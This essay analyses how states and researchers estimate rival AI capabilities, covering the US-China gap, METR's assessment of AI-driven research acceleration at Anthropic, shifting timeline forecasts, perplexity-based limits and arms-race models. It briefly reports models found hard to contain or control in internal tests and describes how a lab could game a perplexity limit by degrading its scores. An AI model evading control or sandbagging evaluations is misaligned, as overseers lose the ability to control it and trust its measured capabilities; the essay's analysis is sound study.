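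People who think Americans are inflating the threat can point to January 2025 and July 2026. Each time, one impressive Chinese model persuaded many people that the American lead was disappearing, much as a parade of bombers did in 1955 and Sputnik did in 1957. Closer study then showed that the headlines had overstated the achievement. The $6 million was the cost of one training run, and Kimi K3 was far behind in cyber skills and soon dropped down the rankings. DeepSeek V4 looked much stronger on the tests its makers reported than on some they left out. China is also short of advanced chips. If the United States treats every release as a defeat, it may spend and build against a rival that is much weaker than it looks, as it did in 1961, when the Soviet Union had four long-range missile launchers.

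The comparison with the missile gap is limited because evaluators in 2026 were testing models they could download, whereas the agencies in 1960 were estimating the size of a missile force they could not find. Missile gap estimates also gave the Soviet Union a large lead, while even Fedasiuk claimed only that China had caught up. An error as large as the one in 1957 is therefore unlikely for open-weight models, but it remains possible for concealed chips and military programmes.

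The opposite view, that Americans keep underrating China, also has historical support. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China's lag has shrunk from up to five years to a few months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Chinese companies have kept pace despite having fewer and slower chips, which suggests that their methods are good and that they might advance quickly if they obtained more. Their progress also does not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the United States has three leading companies, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong laboratories. A measure based only on the best Chinese model misses that depth. American analysts in the 1960s expected the Soviet Union to settle for a small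 missile force, and the Pentagon in 2020 expected China's warheads to take about ten years to double. Both forecasts were too low, and people who explain each Chinese success in AI as copying may be making the same kind of mistake.

The best reply to this is that following is easier than leading. A laboratory that can see what works, and perhaps learn from the leader's outputs, can improve faster than the leader without ever being able to pass it. Chinese models have also stayed several months behind since 2023, according to Epoch AI's figures. If Americans had consistently underrated China's position, and not just its speed, the lag should have disappeared in later measurements.

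A fairly steady lag of about seven months would produce evidence for both views. Each new Chinese model would match something that had amazed people half a year earlier, so China would seem to be catching up until the next American release restored the lead and made the alarm seem false. The evidence through December 2026 fits this pattern better than either a closed gap or an insignificant rival. The two indexes that scaling01 compared also give different forecasts, which should eventually help decide between the two views. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trend in July, but never on Epoch AI's. The wider gap in December is evidence against the first forecast, though the change in the test makes that evidence weaker.

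### How China estimates the United States

Chinese writers often focus on American intentions. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, responded to a paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to slow China's AI development. The article implies that the American lead is insecure. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, treated American abilities as a serious danger. He named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make software weaknesses easier to find and exploit.

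Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, worried about what American companies would do with a permanent lead. He wrote on his personal blog that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One employee's post is not evidence of government policy, but it shows that a researcher at a rival laboratory can take an American lead as a reason to work harder.

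Estimating American strength is in some ways harder than estimating China's. Epoch AI rates its compute figures "Confident" for several DeepSeek models, "Likely" for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, "Speculative" for GPT-5, and "Unknown" for many of Anthropic's and Google's models. The difference is mostly due to openness, since Epoch AI is also unsure about a large closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But the leading American laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so a Chinese analyst has to guess at the kinds of numbers that an American can read in DeepSeek's reports.

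Huxiu repeats one such guess, that a leading American laboratory has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. This implies that DeepSeek has the equivalent of at most 50,000 B300s. SemiAnalysis gave the same number in January 2025, but for a mixture of much slower chips. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the old figure and changed the type of chip. If the figure was copied, the comparison overstates DeepSeek's computing power several times over, and the American advantage is even larger than Huxiu reported.

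## Forecasting AI models that laboratories have not released

Evaluators could test Kimi K3 because anyone could download it, but they cannot test a model that a laboratory uses only internally, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on its July 2025 workshop, calls the growing automation of AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. To avoid that surprise, a state has to estimate how good a rival's unreleased models are and how much they are helping the rival build better ones.

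### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Few outsiders have had a better view of a laboratory's internal progress than METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

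Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish only part of the evidence, which compares how fast scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
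| 95 percent margin for errors in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period and its normal rate was 12, the speed-up was only about 1.6 times. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be wrong.

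Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with the model Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR dated those models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which an outsider would not know.

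METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but said this was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR was right to give this little weight. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers an earlier trial in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19 percent longer.

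### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

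The reason for the redactions is plausible, and it is also why a foreign intelligence service would want those pages. But the redactions are weak evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving. A company would hide its methods from competitors whether those methods had made it 1.3 times faster or three times faster. A foreign analyst who takes the redactions as a sign of something dramatic is repeating the mistake of the analysts who found the absence of weapons in Iraq suspicious.

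METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that there were redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

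### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this in similar terms. METR read a less reassuring private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

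The public sentence stated the central estimate accurately but left out how close that estimate, 1.97, was to the threshold of 2. If the true value could easily be 30 percent higher or lower, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 48 percent. Anthropic believed the estimate leaned high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but readers of the public report couldn't have known the question was so close. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and I find it hard to see what they gained from the other wording.

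METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

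Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

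### Insiders who disagree

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

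These statements may be compatible. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could have kept the index rising at its old rate, which would make it a major factor even without a speed-up. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. And both companies' reports could be accurate if Google is getting less out of AI than Anthropic is.

The disagreement inside METR's own figures is better evidence of how hard the measurement is. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is a factor of about 1.5 either way, after eleven weeks with the data. A foreign analyst would also have to guess which models exist, when staff began using them and how they score. If those guesses add an independent error of a factor of two, and we treat both figures as one standard deviation, the logarithms combine to give

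√((log 1.5)² + (log 2)²) = log 2.2.

The range is 0.9 to 4.5 around a central estimate of 2, so it includes the possibility of no speed-up. I made up the factor of two, and a well-placed spy would reduce it, but the analyst would still face METR's uncertainty even with perfect copies of the company's data.

Staff reports are tempting material for such an analyst because they are easier to obtain than benchmark scores. They are also hard to convert into progress. Cotra starts from the fact that a model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find. If training compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate s, then doubling the total rate with c unchanged requires efficiency to grow at

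2(c + s) − c = c + 2s,

which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If c lies between half of s and all of it, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the sense that output goes with the square root of each, efficiency gains that come 2 to 3 times as fast require labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner, and notes how close that is to the 12 in the polls.

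The match is less impressive when the calculation is reversed. If c equals s and employees really are 12 times as productive, overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast when labour counts for 30 percent, 2.2 times when it counts for half, and 3.3 times when it counts for 70 percent. A single poll result therefore gives estimates across nearly the whole of METR's range. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, instead inferred from Anthropic's published code output that its researchers were more than twice as fast, but said that colleagues disagreed.

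### Reports of stronger models

On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

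Employees' claims that unreleased models are "far more powerful" are good evidence that released models are a poor guide to what the companies have. They are much weaker evidence of how large the difference is, since the phrase could describe three months of progress or a year, and frightened employees are probably more willing than calm ones to talk to a reporter. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

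Faster progress also widens the gap between a laboratory's best model and its best released model, even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose a laboratory always uses a model for four months before releasing it. If the pace of progress doubles, that delay hides as much progress as eight months did before. If the laboratory stops releasing its best models, outsiders who judge by releases will see no progress even though the work continues.

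### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. A scenario is not a median forecast, and by January 2026 two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expected the full automation of coding to come considerably later. The table shows the date by which each saw a 50% chance of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

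| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes about half the time. They concluded that it was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Part of the change also came from Kokotajlo lowering the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

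In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based on "uplift", how many times faster AI makes a software engineer. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

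The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave 4. Starting from 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2029, and starting from 4 puts it in autumn 2027. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the higher figure. Taken literally, a figure of 4 would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee fit four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour.

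In November the group revised its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expect a harder milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given that only even odds before 2029. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's assessment. The group read it as a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, close to 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

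Forecasters are right to change a forecast after such a surprise, but the new dates depend heavily on METR's judgment, which in turn depends on evidence they have not seen. An analyst abroad who collects METR's assessment, Cotra's essay, Mowshowitz's commentary and the new forecasts may treat them as four separate reasons for alarm, although most of the alarm comes from one investigation of one company. Several counts of China's warheads similarly trace back to the Pentagon.

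### Which way the scored forecasts erred

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and published the details. They graded their own work, but the results were not flattering.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey of forecasters: same benchmark, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
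| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Survey of forecasters: combined revenue of leading AI companies | | about twice the forecast |

The forecasters estimated that overall progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to 75 percent, and by August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They had overestimated the models' test scores and underestimated their sales.

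In 2026, by contrast, forecasts have mostly erred by being too low. On 14 January, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. By Mowshowitz's account, Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, that was also too low.

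The size of both errors is still uncertain, partly because the tests are running out of hard questions. METR's 12-hour time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error running from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI observed that because the model could solve some of METR's hardest problems, nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's later evidence suggests that it was real, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

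Experts further from the laboratories differ even more. In a 2023 survey cited by *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), academics gave a median date for human-level AI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expressed scepticism about that forecast. The forecast period is only now arriving.

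### AI models with an old picture of AI

A language model's training data stops at a fixed date, and AI changes faster than almost any other field, so the model's information about a rival's AI goes out of date sooner than its information about missile silos would. Without recent sources, it will tend to describe the systems in its training data as the current ones, and so underestimate what exists now.

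Cotra's forecast illustrates how large the error could be. A model whose training data ended in mid-January 2026 would have learned that the best AI could handle five-hour tasks. By late February that figure would have been wrong by more than a factor of two, and an agency might keep using the model for a year. The model's effective cutoff is also probably earlier than its official one, because people keep writing about a system for years, so the least has been written about the newest systems.

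For unreleased models the delays add up:

shortfall = pace × (age of the model's knowledge + time from internal use to release).

If a forecasting model's knowledge is nine months old, laboratories hold new models for three months before release, and progress is twice as fast as before, the forecast falls short by 24 months of progress at the old rate. The forecasting model may also rate a true report as exaggerated because the claim is far beyond anything in its training data. An analyst who then discounts the report as implausible is relying on outdated training data.

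Telling the model today's date helps only if it also works out how much has probably changed. Giving it recent, dated sources is better, but these include companies' advertising, and a model warned that its knowledge is old may overcorrect and believe all of it. An agency could easily measure the bias by asking the model for the current best score on fifty public benchmarks, first from memory and then with recent documents, and comparing both sets of answers with the published results. The errors from memory would show how far the model's knowledge lags, at least for released systems. The agency should not use them as a fixed correction, because the same model will be further out of date next month.

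### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Some of these disputes would shrink if insiders and outsiders used the same measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the idea came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

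The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 128^(1/4), or about 3.4. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. Lower values mean better predictions, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

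Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it can still measure progress after models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, it registers small improvements, and evaluators can compute it on text written after the model's training. They would still have to agree on which text to use and how to count words, since models split words up differently. They would also need access to the model's probabilities, so a foreign government could not compute the perplexity of a model it had only heard about.

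On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting the next word, so a laboratory near the limit could keep improving its models in ways perplexity does not measure. The 1972 arms agreement had a similar gap, because it froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

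The incentive to cheat also reverses when a limit depends on the score. A company advertising a model wants a low perplexity and might train it on the test passages. A company trying to stay under a limit benefits from a high perplexity, and could degrade the model's predictions on the test while leaving its useful abilities intact. Using new passages would prevent the first kind of cheating but not the second, which would make a rival's strongest model look ordinary and safe.

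## When estimates of a rival speed up an arms race

An overestimate can cause an arms race only if a government acts on it and the rival responds. In a simple model, a small error can turn disarmament into a race.

### How an error becomes a race

Two states have 100 weapons each. Every year, each state sets its next force at k times what it believes the other has, and it believes the other has b times the true number. If the two forces are x and y, then

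next year's x = k × b × y, and next year's y = k × b × x.

With k = 0.9, each state is content to have slightly fewer weapons than its rival. If both estimates are accurate (b = 1), both forces shrink by 10 percent a year. If both states overestimate each other's forces by a quarter (b = 1.25), k × b is 1.125 and both forces grow by 12.5 percent a year, although neither government wants to be ahead. After two years each side has about 125 weapons, the number its rival first estimated.

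| Estimates | Yearly change | Weapons each after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | −10% | 35 |
| One state 25% too high, the other accurate | about +0.6% | 106 |
| Both 25% too high | +12.5% | 325 |
| Both 20% too low | −28% | 4 |

Growth begins when b exceeds 1/k, which here means an overestimate of about 11 percent. One state's error is enough to stop the decline, but rapid growth takes errors on both sides, so it matters whether those errors are independent. If rival intelligence agencies use language models trained on much of the same text, both may overestimate at once. Software could also speed up the cycle. If each side responded every quarter instead of every year, the same 25 percent error would produce growth of 60 percent a year.

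Even a constant overestimate can sustain a large force. If each state keeps 90% as many weapons as it thinks its rival has, and always overestimates by ten, each force settles at 90 weapons, the solution to x = 0.9 × (x + 10), instead of shrinking to zero.

The model leaves out budgets, which would stop such growth long before both forces had grown 34-fold in thirty years. It also leaves out states' aims, although a state planning a conquest may build weapons regardless of what its rival does. Domestic politics is missing too, including the armed services and manufacturers that want a weapon for their own reasons. The Cold War fits the model only in part, since the United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 while the Soviet missile force kept growing.

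Many errors in estimates never affect what a government builds. Garthoff lists American overestimates of Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters in the mid-1950s, and underestimates of medium bombers and soldiers. None of these errors had an important influence on national policy, but the supposed bomber and missile gaps did, after they had alarmed the public.

### Treating the rival's forces as given

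In the model, an analyst cannot forecast a rival's forces (y) without knowing what their own side's forces (x) will be. American estimators nearly always tried to forecast Soviet forces without knowing what American forces would be. Garthoff thinks one reason they overlooked Soviet reactions to American forces was that they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. It was only in the late 1950s and early 1960s that estimators could plainly acknowledge that Soviet leaders also had security concerns and wanted to deter an attack. When Soviet forces grew again in the late 1970s, estimators again tended to infer offensive intentions.

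In June 1961 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 1,450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965, then grew, passing 1,450 in 1971. By then the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles of its own. By acting on forecasts like this one, Americans may have prompted the buildup the Air Force had wrongly predicted for 1966, but the dates alone cannot prove that. Soviet leaders might have wanted to match the United States whatever its analysts wrote.

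Analysts can avoid the mistake by giving two forecasts, one for each choice their own government might make. With k = 0.9 and accurate estimates, the rival will have 90 weapons next year if we now have 100, and 180 if we have 200. A single forecast of 180 doesn't show that our own government can change that number. Forecasting software has the same fault if its designers enter the rival's growth rate as a constant.

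### Underestimates and the shock of discovery

Underestimates shrink both forces in the table, but if a rival is building for reasons of its own, an underestimate only delays the response. Suppose a rival goes from 100 weapons to 200 in five years. A state that knows this and follows the 0.9 rule grows gradually from 90 to 180. If its analysts think the rival has reached only 120, it will have 108. When it learns the truth, it will want 180 at once, two-thirds more than it has. If its analysts, embarrassed by their mistake, then add 25 percent to their estimate to be safe, it will want 225, more than twice what it has.

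Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after Sputnik revealed that progress. The United States then failed in one hurried attempt in December before it put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

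From 1954 until March 1957, American agencies expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. They then moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction to Sputnik" and to the first Soviet test of such a missile.

If nobody discovers the weapon, there may be no panic. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit its secrecy with preventing a race. The case is weak evidence for this, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb in response.

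### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Learning as much as possible about a rival may not always make a race safer. Correcting an overestimate always helps in the reaction model, but that model covers only the number of weapons. In a race for a new technology, the main danger may be that the winner builds it carelessly.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is enmity. At h = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

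Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − h)s. The follower therefore stays back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − h)s, which means s ≤ Δ/h.

If the leader chose any more safety than this, the follower would have reason to cut corners and pass it. With h = 1, a leader at 1.5 and a follower at 1.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 2, each does best by setting its safety at half its capability. The same leader then chooses 0.75, and the risk falls to 25 percent. But if the follower is only at 0.4, openness helps, because the leader can see that it is far ahead and choose complete safety.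 Under secrecy, the risk would still be 25 percent.

The results below average over all possible pairs of teams, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the two teams know | Disaster risk, h = 1 and μ = 2 | Disaster risk, h = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Openness is worse than secrecy in the first case and better in the second, so the model doesn't support a general rule that rivals should keep secrets from each other. If nothing else changes, lower enmity between the teams reduces the risk, whatever they know.

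The model assumes that all information is accurate, but it is easy to add a mistake. If a leader with a capability of 1.5 believes that a follower at 0.4 is really at 1.2, it cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts an unnecessary 70 percent risk of disaster. Surprisingly, the opposite mistake can reduce the risk. If the leader believes that a follower at 1.2 is at 0.4, it chooses complete safety, and a follower that knows about the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent if both had known the truth.

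The better team always wins in that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, a team with a lead of d in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 95 percent if m is 30. When small leads rarely settle the matter, cutting corners gains little, and open information makes the race safer because weak followers see no point in gambling. When small leads are decisive, open information makes it more dangerous. In the example they plot, with high enmity, the switch comes at m = 6.

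Nobody has measured how surely a small lead would win an AI race (m), and m can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was within reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk. An estimate that describes the rival correctly can therefore still do harm if it exaggerates how surely a small lead will win.

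Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, but the United States kept building its own after satellites revealed this in 1961. The model is also about accidents caused by neglecting safety, not the number of missiles, and its players never hold false beliefs, whereas the Americans wrongly thought they were behind.

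### What states hide and what they show

In the models, what each state knows is fixed, but states choose what to reveal. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) consider a small state that can buy advanced weapons and a big power that might attack it. The big power may be a type that always attacks, a type that never does, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks if it knows that the small state is unarmed, but is less willing to if the small state may have weapons.

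Suppose the small state would lose 10 in an attack, the weapons cost 3, and there is a 40 percent chance that the big power is an opportunist. If inspectors will reveal whether the state is armed, and visible weapons deter every opportunist, buying them costs 3 and prevents an average loss of 4. Without inspections, secret weapons deter only opportunists whom suspicion would deter anyway. Their only other use is in fighting off an attack, which may not be worth 3. In this example, a demand for inspections gives the small state a reason to arm.

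Ambiguity has risks too, because an opportunist may attack a state that turns out to be armed. It can also fail to deter, as when Saddam Hussein kept his enemies guessing and the United States invaded anyway. Baliga and Sjöström allow for this, since a big power in their model may attack out of fear that a reckless leader will share his weapons with terrorists.

A state that does have a secret capability must choose whether to reveal it. A capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but a rival that learns of it may find a way to defeat it. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the decision depends on whether the state could replace the capability and how well the rival could respond. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. According to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), a spy ring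 then told the Soviet Union, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost.

A state can also reveal only part of a capability. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about how they worked. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a state can show what a weapon does and withhold the technical details. An AI company does much the same when it publishes a model's test scores but not its methods.

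Analysts who estimate a rival's capabilities from what it displays therefore see a skewed sample, with too many capabilities that are replaceable or hard to counter and too few that depend on surprise. AI-assisted hacking probably depends on surprise, because a target can repair a software flaw once it knows about it. Some displays are also meant to mislead. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal just enough to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

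### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why two states seldom agree to limit weapons and let inspectors in, even when both could save money by doing so. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage it would rather use than keep the agreement. For example, if catching cheating requires access to 60 percent of a country's military sites, but access to more than 40 percent would tempt the other side to attack, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

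In their model, the two sides could always reach a deal, however much they distrusted each other, if inspection revealed nothing else of military value. Deals are difficult because inspectors may also see other secrets kept in the same place. By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage, without inspectors.

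### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that would tie estimates of rival AI much more directly to the use of force. They argue that no major state would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be heading towards such control, and they want to turn this expectation into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to, as a last resort, bombing data centres.

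Deterrence works only if each side can tell roughly how far the other has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or miss a new design that needs few chips. Each side might also strike early because it expects the other to. Spying to check on a project can also look like an attempt to steal it.

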